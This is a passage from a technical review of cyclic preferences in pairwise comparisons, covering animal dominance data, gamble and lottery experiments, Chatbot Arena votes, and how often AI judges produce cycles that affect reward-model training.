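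However, these simulations favor models with a cyclic part. The data come from the paper's own model, with equal weight on the scores and the triangle loops. Random covariates also add more to the curl part than to the gradient part, because the curl part has four times as many dimensions. The cyclic share must therefore have averaged between about 53% and 77%. Good results at those levels do not show that the model can detect a cyclic share of a few percent.

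The first real dataset covers 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937, or about 238 per pair. The covariates were sex and whether two birds were mates. Sex can affect only the gradient part, because each bird has a single value for sex and the effect on a pair is the difference between the two birds' values. Being mates is a property of the pair, so it can also contribute to the cyclic part. Males had a log-odds advantage of 1.77 over females, equivalent to winning 85% of fights. Being mates had an effect of −0.16, slightly favoring the female.

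The estimated cyclic share was 43%, and the two covariates explained about a third of the cyclic part. Every posterior sample contained a majority cycle. In one cycle, a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her.

The second dataset has 503 encounters among nine guanacos, about 14 per pair. The model gave a 63% probability that the animals had an order without majority cycles, which leaves the question open. The only adult male could be placed last, but the order among most of the females depended on the choice of prior. The contrast with the first dataset fits the sample sizes calculated above, where 14 votes per pair are barely enough to detect a cycle of 67% majorities and 238 are enough to detect much weaker ones.

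Even the canary result does not prove that the birds' dominance was cyclic at any one moment. Female canaries could become dominant during the breeding season, and Okahara and colleagues acknowledge that changes over time may appear in both the gradient and curl parts. Suppose the order is A, B, C in summer and C, A, B in winter. If B and C fight mainly in summer, and C and A mainly in winter, the totals show a cycle that existed in neither season. The covariates cannot correct for this because they must stay fixed for each pair. In preference data, the same restriction rules out using the date of a vote, the rater's identity or which response came first as covariates.

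### Why a significant cyclic part does not reveal its cause

If enough votes confirm Condorcet's cycle with two-thirds majorities, the result could come from his three groups of consistent raters, or from a population in which every rater has the same cyclic preferences and votes in line with them two times in three. If the items are language models, the mixture of prompts described earlier could also produce it.

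Uneven attention alone can also produce a large cyclic part, as in the earlier example with log odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. But it cannot produce a majority cycle in Xing's model without default leanings. Attention in that model multiplies the true difference in value and cannot be negative, so the more valuable response always wins the majority.

Xing proves that win probabilities cannot separate value, attention and default leanings. For any values and levels of attention, the model reproduces the data exactly if each pair's default leaning equals its observed log odds minus attention times the value difference. All three rows below give the example's log odds. The last two columns list the pairs in the order A–B, A–C, B–C.

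| Values of A, B, C | Attention | Default leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.044, 0.04, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3.0 |

A is the best response in the first two rows, by very different amounts, and the worst in the third. If we rule out default leanings, the majorities determine the order of the values but not the distances between them.

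### What response times add

Xing reanalyzed an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel to show that people's attention or acuity varies. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known on every trial. One step of difference raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.45 for the least sensitive person (61% correct) and by 2.70 for the most sensitive (94% correct).

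Differences of this size matter if different people judge different pairs. Suppose A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The least sensitive person compares A with B and A with C, and the most sensitive compares B with C. The log odds are 0.45 for A over B, 0.90 for A over C and 2.70 for B over C, so the cycle sum is 2.25, more than in Condorcet's circle. The least-squares scores also wrongly rank B (0.75) above A (0.45). If both people judged every pair equally often, the cycle sum would fall to about 0.70 and A would come first. Assigning raters to pairs at random therefore removes much of the problem, but not all.

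Response times carried more information about the size of the difference than the answers did. A single answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and average times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, although people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

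Xing argues that annotation platforms should release response times, which could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that raters fail to resolve. The experiment supports this only in part, because it varied the size of the difference but did not hide large differences. A rater who overlooks a subtle factual error has no reason to respond differently from one who sees two equally good answers. The experiment also used a perceptual task with a correct answer, which may be a poor guide to how people judge long texts.

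### What repeated votes and rater identities add

Knowing which rater cast each vote can distinguish explanations that pooled votes cannot. If each rater judges all three pairs, we can count how many raters give cyclic answers. In Condorcet's population, none do. If instead every rater favours the cyclic answer on each pair with probability 2/3, independently across pairs, the expected share of raters with cyclic answers is 8/27 + 1/27, or one third. Ten such raters would all give consistent answers less than 2% of the time, so 30 votes can distinguish two populations whose pooled probabilities are identical.

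A rater who gives cyclic answers once may have made a mistake. To check whether the cycle persists, researchers can show the same person the same pairs again, in a new order and preferably after a delay. Estimating one person's cycle sum takes as many votes as before, so even a cycle in which the rater prefers each response to the next 67% of the time requires 39 judgments of the same three responses. Few people could make that many without remembering their earlier answers.

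Rater identities are also needed to estimate the noise, because one person's votes can be correlated and the usual tests treat all votes as independent. When a person ranks three equally good responses, the number of pairwise preferences that favor one direction around the cycle is always 1 or 2. Its variance is 1/4, compared with 3/4 for three independent votes. A test that assumes independence then overstates the standard error by a factor of 1.7 and can miss real cycles. If three raters instead vote on every pair a hundred times each, the test understates the standard error for the population. The 300 votes per pair measure those three people's preferences precisely, but they still come from a sample of three. To draw conclusions about the population, a bootstrap has to resample raters instead of single votes.

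For mixed prompts, the developer needs several responses to the same prompt and votes on every pair. To check for uneven attention, they could give some raters more time or a list of verified errors in each response. If the cyclic part shrinks for those raters, inattention was probably part of the cause. If it stays the same, disagreement about what makes a good answer is the more likely cause.

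## Observed human choices: how much cyclic structure they contain

Most experiments on cyclic preferences use gambles, because the experimenter can set the odds and prizes and pay people according to their choices. In these experiments, some people's choices form cycles that no scores can reproduce, at least when the experimenter designs the gambles to produce them. Votes that people cast for other reasons are more like the data a developer has. The cyclic part of the Chatbot Arena votes is small, but larger than chance would explain.

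### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. He used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the fifth offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. People saw the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made neighboring gambles look almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore that small difference and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when choosing between the first and last gambles, where the difference was obvious.

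A rater comparing chatbot answers could follow the same rule. Suppose three answers become slightly more accurate and slightly longer from the first to the third. A rater who cares most about accuracy but overlooks small differences in it will prefer the shorter answer in each neighboring pair, but will prefer the third answer to the first.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers tended towards the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight had a majority cycle in their repeated choices, always in the predicted direction. By Tversky's test, the cycles were significant at the 5% level for five people.

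The first participant preferred each gamble to the next between 75% and 85% of the time, but preferred the last to the first 85% of the time. A Hodge decomposition of this person's choices across the ten pairs gives a cyclic share of 98%, and sampling noise would account for only about an eighth of the cyclic part. The best-fitting scores for the five gambles are almost equal, even though the person had a clear favorite in most pairs.

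Small changes to the gambles made the pattern less common. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the task with three sets of gambles. Students met his screening criterion if they chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and the better chance in the pair of extremes. Thirteen met it with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize to ten cents. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would have a 5 in 32 chance of meeting it, so we would expect between five and six of 36 such people to do so. A student who chose the larger prize in exactly three neighboring pairs could also meet the criterion with a consistent ranking of all five gambles. The counts therefore show that the spacing matters, but they don't measure how many students had cyclic preferences.

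### Two definitions of a violation

Tversky counted an option as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, so he treated a majority cycle in one person's choices as a cyclic preference. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reject this definition, because one person can hold the rankings of all three of Condorcet's raters at different times. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, and always meets her student at whichever of two proposed places is closer to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the places by distance is transitive every day, but over many meetings she chooses the first of three places over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two thirds of the time.

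They therefore ask whether some mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps round a circle. The probabilities of the three steps can therefore add up to at most 200%, and Condorcet's balanced cycle, with 67% on each step, is exactly at the limit. The two definitions can disagree in both directions:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority cycle? | Can consistent rankings produce it? | Can Bradley–Terry scores produce it? |
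|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 33% | yes | yes | no |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | no | no | no |
| 75% | 67% | 86% | no | yes | yes |

In the second row, the ranking must be A above B above C in at least 80% of cases, so A must beat C at least that often.

By this standard, the evidence from Tversky's experiment is weak. His first participant chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60% of the time, and the fifth over the first 85% of the time. These add up to 215%, which is over the limit, but with only 20 judgments per pair the excess could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants exceeded the limits significantly. A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test and found only one significant violation even on his own definition. A later Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues favored Tversky's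 conclusion, but it did not consider mixtures of rankings.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times. Only one student's choices broke the limits significantly, in two of the three sets. The researchers also tested 107 datasets that pooled answers from many people and found four significant violations, about as many as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. In simulations, their test caught 77% of violations drawn at random from all possible choice probabilities, though small violations would be harder to catch.

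Their replication also shows that a count of cycles reveals little about whether a student's choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings. They split each student's answers into 20 rounds, with one answer per pair, and counted the cyclic triples among the 200 triples in each gamble set. The two data sets that significantly violated the mixture model had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while those that fit it had from 0 to 55. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce about 50.

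Whichever definition is right, a Bradley–Terry model with one set of scores cannot reproduce the first participant's choices, whether they came from a cyclic preference or from switching between consistent rankings. The cause matters only for the remedy, as with Condorcet's raters. For example, a separate set of scores for each building would predict the professor's choices.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

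Butler and Pogrebna found much stronger cycles in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018). They asked 100 University of Warwick students to choose between the lotteries in 11 triples, then to make all the choices again after a break. Each student played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

In the triple with the most cycles, lottery X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. Across both rounds, students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% and X over Z 73%. These percentages add up to 209%, more than any mixture of consistent rankings allows. The cycle sum is 2.5, versus 2.08 for Condorcet's circle, and the cyclic share is 96%.

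In that triple, 59% of the sets of three answers were cyclic. If people drew a fresh consistent ranking before every choice, at most a third would be cyclic. But Butler and Pogrebna already knew from a small pilot, in which 19 of 27 people gave cyclic answers, that this triple was prone to cycles. When they swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z and raised Z's top prize to £30, the number of cyclic sets fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

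Excluding one control triple, 26.5% of the sets were cyclic. That average is weak evidence by itself, since coin tosses would give 25%. The repeated answers are more informative. Students gave the same three answers in both rounds in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those 366 were cyclic. The half of the students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cyclic sets out of 20, compared with 4.6 for the other half. If cycles came mainly from carelessness, we would expect the opposite. In the control triple, 51 students repeated a non-cyclic pattern and only one repeated a cycle.

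Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected to both earlier definitions. Pooling people's choices can hide cycles as well as create them. Suppose half of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the reverse preferences. Everyone's preferences are cyclic, but every pooled probability is 50%, so the data contain no majority cycle and stay within the limits on mixtures. Hodge decomposition of the pooled data would also miss the cycles, because giving A, B and C equal scores fits those data perfectly.

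Birnbaum's alternative assumes that each person has one true pattern of preferences, possibly cyclic, and sometimes answers wrongly. We can estimate the error rate e from repeated choices, because a person's two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In the ten main triples, answers differed 32% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 20% if all pairs are equally difficult. At that rate, a person with a consistent ranking would give a particular cycle in both rounds less than 2% of the time. In the triple described above, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice.

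Birnbaum let error rates differ between pairs and found convincing cycles in three of the 11 triples, where an estimated 51%, 38% and 34% of people had truly cyclic preferences. The average estimate for cycles in that direction across all 11 triples was 18%. The model fits the triples with the 38% and 34% estimates reasonably well, but the 51% estimate is less secure because the model fits that triple poorly. Of the 59 students who gave its main cycle in the first round, 33 gave another pattern in the second, while only 13 students switched to the cycle. The students had ranked the three lotteries between the rounds, which may have changed their preferences.

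The lotteries came from a mathematical paradox in which X will probably pay more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X. People who always choose the likely winner would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, but surprisingly, most of the cycles went the other way. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted that the evidence for those reverse cycles was stronger and called the reanalysis largely consistent with the original results. Both sides therefore agree that some people in this experiment had cyclic preferences, but they disagree about the best method for showing it.

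In the ranking task, students who had chosen Z over Y as a pair ranked Z above Y among all three lotteries only 47% of the time. Students repeated their choices between pairs 68% of the time, so ordinary inconsistency does not explain the drop. Asking raters to rank several responses at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, removes cycles, but it may also produce different preferences from asking about separate pairs.

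Response times offer another way to separate cyclic preferences from mistakes. People usually decide slowly when two options are close in value, and those are also the choices they are most likely to get wrong. A cycle made up entirely of fast choices is therefore hard to explain as error. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) applied this idea to two earlier experiments with repeated choices. They called a choice fast if the person's average response time on that pair was below that person's median.

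| Dataset | Possible cycles per person | Majority cycles found | Cycles in which all choices were fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) | 95 | 19.5 (21%) | 10.6 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) | 306 | 47.2 (15%) | 42.6 |

This simple count does not rule out someone like the professor, who could choose quickly every day and still produce a cycle over the term. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test that combines response times with choice frequencies. They report that a substantial share of the cycles passes this test too, and that no model of consistent preferences with noise can explain those cycles, even if the preferences change over time.

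These experiments show that cyclic preferences exist in individuals, but the rates they found do not carry over to chatbot responses, because experimenters chose many of the gambles expecting cycles. The spacing between qualities needed for cycles may be rare or common in responses sampled from a language model.

### Movie ratings and crowdsourced judgments

When Jiang and colleagues proposed Hodge decomposition for rankings, they tried it on Netflix ratings of six movies. Average ratings drifted over the years, so they compared two movies using only ratings from customers who rated both in the same month. Star ratings are already scores, so one customer's ratings within a month cannot form a cycle. Any cyclic part must come from combining ratings across customers or months.

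The cyclic share depended strongly on how the paper measured the comparisons. It was 0.30 for the share of customers who rated one movie above the other minus the share who rated it below, 0.77 for average differences in stars, and 1.15 for ratios of ratings. A share above 1 is impossible under the paper's definition, so at least that figure must be wrong. The paper left out log odds, the scale a Bradley–Terry model uses, because the results were poor. It also did not estimate how much of the cyclic part was noise.

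Their check on individual pairs flagged *Witness* and *October Sky*. In two triangles, the cycle's effect on this pair was 3.6 and 4.1 times the gap between the movies' scores. The gap was only 0.004, so the effect was only about 0.015. The flag is a good reason to distrust the order of these two nearly tied movies, but a large ratio does not mean that the cycle is strong.

Later studies applied the method to judgments from paid online workers and treated much of the cyclic part as a problem with data quality. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) describes a way to find unreliable judgments by searching for corrections to individual comparisons that would account for the cyclic part, with a penalty to keep the corrections few. In the earlier four-item example, where D beats A contrary to all the other results, correcting that comparison removes the whole cyclic part.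 In a balanced cycle of three items, correcting any one comparison would work equally well, so the data provide no basis for singling out any one as unreliable.

Some cycles come from careless work. A worker who always clicks the left option produces a perfect cycle if A appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Even if workers choose the left option only 60% of the time between equally good items, this layout gives a large cycle sum of 1.2. Showing each pair equally often in both orders cancels the bias. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* instead adds a term for each worker's position bias and treats a large value as a sign of carelessness.

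*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) separates position bias from each worker's personal departures from the common ranking. This makes it a better starting point for preference data, because a developer would want to remove the bias but may want to keep the personal differences. However, a rater with an unusual but sincere preference can still look the same as an outlier.

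### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested the Bradley–Terry model on a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that compare 64 language models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. Restricting the data to the largest connected group of models then left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. These pairs average about 200 votes each but make up only 15% of the 496 possible pairs.

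| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyclic share in the votes | 4.2% |
| Average cyclic share from noise alone | 2.5% |
| 95th percentile from noise alone | 3.5% |
| Bootstrap p-value | 0.008 |
| Extra loss from using one score per model | 0.0034 bits per comparison |
| Extra loss after a rough correction for noise | 0.0013 bits per comparison |

The noise figures come from a bootstrap with 2,000 simulated datasets. The likelihood-ratio test supports this result, with a statistic of 70.6 compared with an average of 43 under noise alone (p = 0.007). So one score per language model nearly, but not fully, explains these votes. Noise alone would produce a cyclic share more than half as large as the one observed. The corrected loss is the same as from misjudging the win rate in an even contest by about two percentage points. The loss for Condorcet's balanced cycle is about 60 times as large.

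The result is fairly robust to the choice of pairs. The cyclic part remains significant with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). The evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. The p-value then rises to 0.06 on the same 74 pairs, and the result is clearly not significant when pairs with few votes are also included.

Xing suggests that the ties dilute the real votes with uninformative ones. This is possible, but a tie can also be a sincere judgment that two answers are equally good, and leaving out ties, nearly a third of the votes, changes the question to what people prefer when they have a preference. The test may also make a real cyclic part harder to detect when ties are included. A tie counted as half a win varies less than a win or a loss, so a simulation that produces only wins and losses would overstate the noise by up to 45%. The evidence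 for a cyclic part is therefore good for decisive votes but inconclusive for all votes together.

The votes also do not show which models form cycles. The most cyclic triangle is about three standard errors from zero, which is not unusual for the largest of so many triangles. A cyclic part of this size can exist without any majority cycle.

This test compares language models across many prompts, so the mixture of prompts may account for some of the cyclic part. The platform also chose which models to compare, so the prompts and voters may have differed between pairs. The votes cannot show whether preferences among several responses to the same prompt are cyclic.

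The number of votes needed to measure that directly depends on which of the results above is the better guide. If cycles among responses were as strong as in Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic triple, 18 votes per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting one. If the misfit were as small as in the Arena votes, a single triple of responses would need about 1,450 votes per pair. A study could spread those votes over many prompts, as long as each pair got at least two votes.

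## Observed AI judges: how often their comparisons form cycles

A language model can cheaply compare the same responses hundreds of times, which few people could do, and a fresh prompt for each pair keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Developers already use language models as judges in place of human raters. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that AI judges both label training data and evaluate finished models. A developer can ask an AI judge to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, so that the prompt's comparison graph contains loops. If the verdicts are used to train a reward model, any cycles in them enter its training data, whether or not human preferences contain the same cycles.

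AI judges produce cycles, typically in a few percent of triples but in more than 10% in some tests. Two research groups removed the cycles before training. The resulting models improved slightly, but the gains could be noise.

### Circular triads and the coefficient of consistency

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a way to measure how consistent a single judge is. Suppose the judge compares every pair of n items once, with no ties. A circular triad is a set of three items in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. In any other triple, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with W wins does this in W(W − 1)/2 triples, so the number of circular triads is

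T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ W(i)(W(i) − 1)/2.

T can be at most n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency compares T with this maximum:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

ζ is 1 for a consistent ranking and 0 when the verdicts are as cyclic as possible. It is a coarse measure for small sets. Suppose a judge ranks four responses A, B, C, D but picks D over A. The responses then have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so T is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, the maximum for four items, and that one reversed verdict lowers ζ from 1 to 0. Random verdicts on four items would average 0.5.

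Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe ζ as a one-number summary of the curl part. The relation is exact if each verdict counts as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. A circular triad then has a curl of 3 or −3, and any other triple has a curl of 1 or −1. When the judge has compared every pair, the squared size of the curl part is the sum of the squared curls divided by n, which gives

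cyclic share = (n − 2)/(3n) + 16T/(n²(n − 1)).

The first term is the curl share we found earlier for a single consistent ranking, 17% for four items and 26% for nine. Pokharel and colleagues say that the curl is negligible when ζ is near 1, but with single verdicts it cannot fall below this share. Like Copeland's rule, ζ also ignores margins.

### Measured rates

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. They asked each judge about every pair three times and took the majority verdict. Cycle rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. The paper doesn't report how many triples were tested or a rate for human raters, so we can't tell how precise these figures are or whether people would do better.

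*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. On average, a judge's comparisons of the four responses contained at least one cycle for 4.9% of prompts. The highest rate was 6.7%, for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had relatively few cycles, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fewest cycles but poor accuracy. All the judges in the studies described here date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

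Within one model family, the larger model was more consistent. Using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses, Tripathi and colleagues found cyclic verdicts in 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B.

To study decisions about scarce services, Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models judge which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. Each of the four datasets contained 325 to 698 cases. The judges compared a random 40% of the pairs, enough to estimate the rate of circular triples from those in which all three pairs were compared. ζ ranged from 0.79 (5.2% of triples circular) to 0.93 (1.8%).

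The study also measured whether a judge's ranking stayed the same from one run to the next. Its measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here are the results for two of the datasets, with ζ converted to the share of circular triads:

| Judge | Families: circular triads | Families: τ between runs | Patients: circular triads | Patients: τ between runs |
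|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 0.880 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6% | 0.885 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 0.930 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

Qwen had the most circular triads in both datasets but also the most stable ranking, though for patients its lead in stability was tiny. This is possible because consistency within a run and stability between runs are different properties. A judge that draws a new random ranking for each run never produces a circular triad, but its rankings are unrelated to each other. Over many runs, its verdicts average out to 50% for every pair, which leaves no cyclic part that a reward model would fail to represent. Averaging would not weaken the cycles of a judge that gave the same cyclic verdicts in every run.

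The published figures do not show which kind of cycle these models produce. Each run used a different sample of pairs, and τ compares the final rankings, which contain no cycles. A better check would be to rerun the same pairs and see whether the same triads are circular again.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triads stayed about constant as they included more cases. They conclude that the judges' errors do not follow a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, in which the share would fall in inverse proportion to the square of the number of items. But each added item in that model extends the range of scores, while their larger samples came from the same population as the smaller ones. A random subset of cases has the same expected share of circular triads as the full set, whatever process produced the verdicts, so the constant rate is not evidence against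 the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why the rates are not comparable

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max. Each question has answers from seven language models, and the figure is the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group. A single tie can make a group cyclic. Suppose a judge ranks the seven answers consistently but can't decide between the first and the third. The method treats a tie as a win in both directions, so the top three answers form a loop. Three of the seven answers, or 43%, then count as cyclic, even though no majority cycle exists.

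| Study | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | triples of answers, leaving aside some as untestable | 4.7% to 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | samples in which A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C | 7.6% and 10.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | prompts with any cycle among four responses | 4.9% on average |
| Pokharel and colleagues | all triples | 1.8% to 5.2% |
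| Yu and colleagues | answers in a cyclic group, out of seven per question | 68% |

Some of these rates can be converted to a common scale, the percentage of triples that are circular. Without ties, four responses with a cycle contain one or two circular triads among their four triples. A rate of 4.9% of prompts therefore corresponds to between 1.2% and 2.5% of triples. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle in 62.5% of prompts and 25% of triples.

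Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third can't then complete a cycle. If they left these triples out of the total, their reported rates are higher than the share of all triples that form cycles. For Gemini-2.5-flash, the reported 15.3% would become about 11% of all triples, assuming the answers came in random order.

Ties affect the measures in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues draw no edge for a tie, so ties can only remove cycles. Yu and colleagues draw two edges, and when they let Qwen2.5-Max declare ties, its cycle rate rose on all five sets of questions. A judge that cannot or does not declare ties has to choose between equally good answers. Tripathi and colleagues gave four open models pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, with "tie" as an option. The models chose it for only 2% to 7% of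 pairs, but when they rated each response separately, the ratings were equal for 85% to 93% of pairs. Their choices between equally good responses may be close to random, which would make about a quarter of triples cyclic, or they may follow an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, which would produce no cycles.

A judge that favors the first answer can also produce cycles, for the same reason as a worker who always clicks on the left. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, agreement with human choices fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 1.7 for Llama-4-Scout, but rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The judges that were more sensitive to order also had more cycles, although three judges are too few to establish a link.

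Researchers often have the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders, then combine the results. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested two ways of combining them with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 57% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73% when they averaged the probabilities first and then took the most probable verdict. The first method turns many conflicts between orders into ties, while the second usually produces a winner, so the same model outputs can give different numbers of cycles.

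Cycles should be more common among answers of similar quality, a pattern that Pokharel and colleagues report from earlier research. RewardBench 2 includes one clearly better response, which makes the task easier. During reinforcement learning, all the responses to a prompt come from the same model, so they are probably closer in quality and cycles may be more common.

A judge's probabilities would allow a better measurement than any of these counts. If a judge gives 73% to "A is better" and 27% to "B is better", the log odds are about 1, and a researcher can use that number in Hodge decomposition without collecting hundreds of repeated votes. This works less well if the judge reasons in writing before it answers, because the written reasoning has almost settled the verdict by then. Wang and colleagues found that the average spread of GPT-4o's verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without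 reasoning and 0.002 with it. To recover the true log odds, a researcher would have to run the judge's reasoning many times.

### Removing cycles before training

Liu and colleagues remove cycles during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses and an AI judge compares every pair. The method deletes the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, which is the same problem as finding a Kemeny ranking. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

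In the example where D beats A against the order A, B, C, D, wins minus losses are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Deleting D's win over A changes them to 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the full order. In a balanced cycle of three, deleting any one verdict would remove the cycle. If the method deletes C's win over A, the rewards become 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The three were tied in the raw verdicts, so the ranking in the training signal comes from an arbitrary choice of which verdict to delete.

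They trained two models on 1,000 user prompts and tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that another AI judge grades:

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Separate rating for each response | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Win rate, cycles included | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Wins minus losses, cycles removed | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Removing cycles raised scores by 1.3 and 0.5 points. Each score is the best at any step of two training runs, so differences of this size could be due to luck. On a writing benchmark, the smaller model did slightly worse with cycles removed.

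In another test with the larger model, the win-rate reward scored 51.2. Breaking cycles by deleting random verdicts scored 51.6, deleting the fewest verdicts scored 52.7, and reversing verdicts scored 51.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of verdicts to delete is critical. But if reversal acts on the same verdicts as deletion, the two produce almost the same rewards. In the example, reversing D's win gives 3, 1, −1 and −3, the same order with slightly different spacing. The 1.7-point gap between these two similar methods suggests that the benchmark scores are noisy. The paper also lists identical scores for its method in this test and the main one, although it reports using different judge prompts for them.

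Across four judge prompts, removing cycles did not help most where they were most common. The gain was 0.6 points both with the prompt that had the most cycles (6.7% on RewardBench 2) and with the prompt that had the fewest (2.3%). If cycles were what limited the win-rate reward, the gain should have been larger with the first prompt.

Yu and colleagues instead cleaned the data used to train a judge. Qwen2.5-Max compared answers from 14 language models. The researchers then ranked the answers in each cyclic group by number of wins and discarded verdicts that disagreed with this ranking, about 20% of the data. In a balanced cycle, all the answers have the same number of wins, so this method discards every verdict rather than creating an arbitrary order.

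Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining data reduced the share of answers in cyclic groups to 50.5% on average, compared with 64.3% when training on all the data. Discarding a random 20% had little effect, so the improvement in consistency came from the filter. But agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions on a test of roughly 650.

A more consistent judge does not necessarily match people's preferences better. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice. Removing cycles would not correct a bias toward longer answers if the judge applied it consistently.

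### Is a cycle an error?

Like *Voting with the Graph*, both methods assume that a cycle contains at least one wrong verdict. This is reasonable when the answers have a correct order, as when one solution to a math problem is right and the others are wrong, or when the answers are nearly equal. Yu and colleagues compare the second case to a person sorting similar shades between yellow and orange who cannot tell neighboring shades apart.

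Their own second explanation for cycles does not involve an error. Suppose a judge compares three answers on rigor, vividness and richness, and prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of the three:

| Answer | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on rigor and vividness, B beats C on rigor and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. The filter would delete the judge's verdicts even though the judge applied its rule correctly to every pair.

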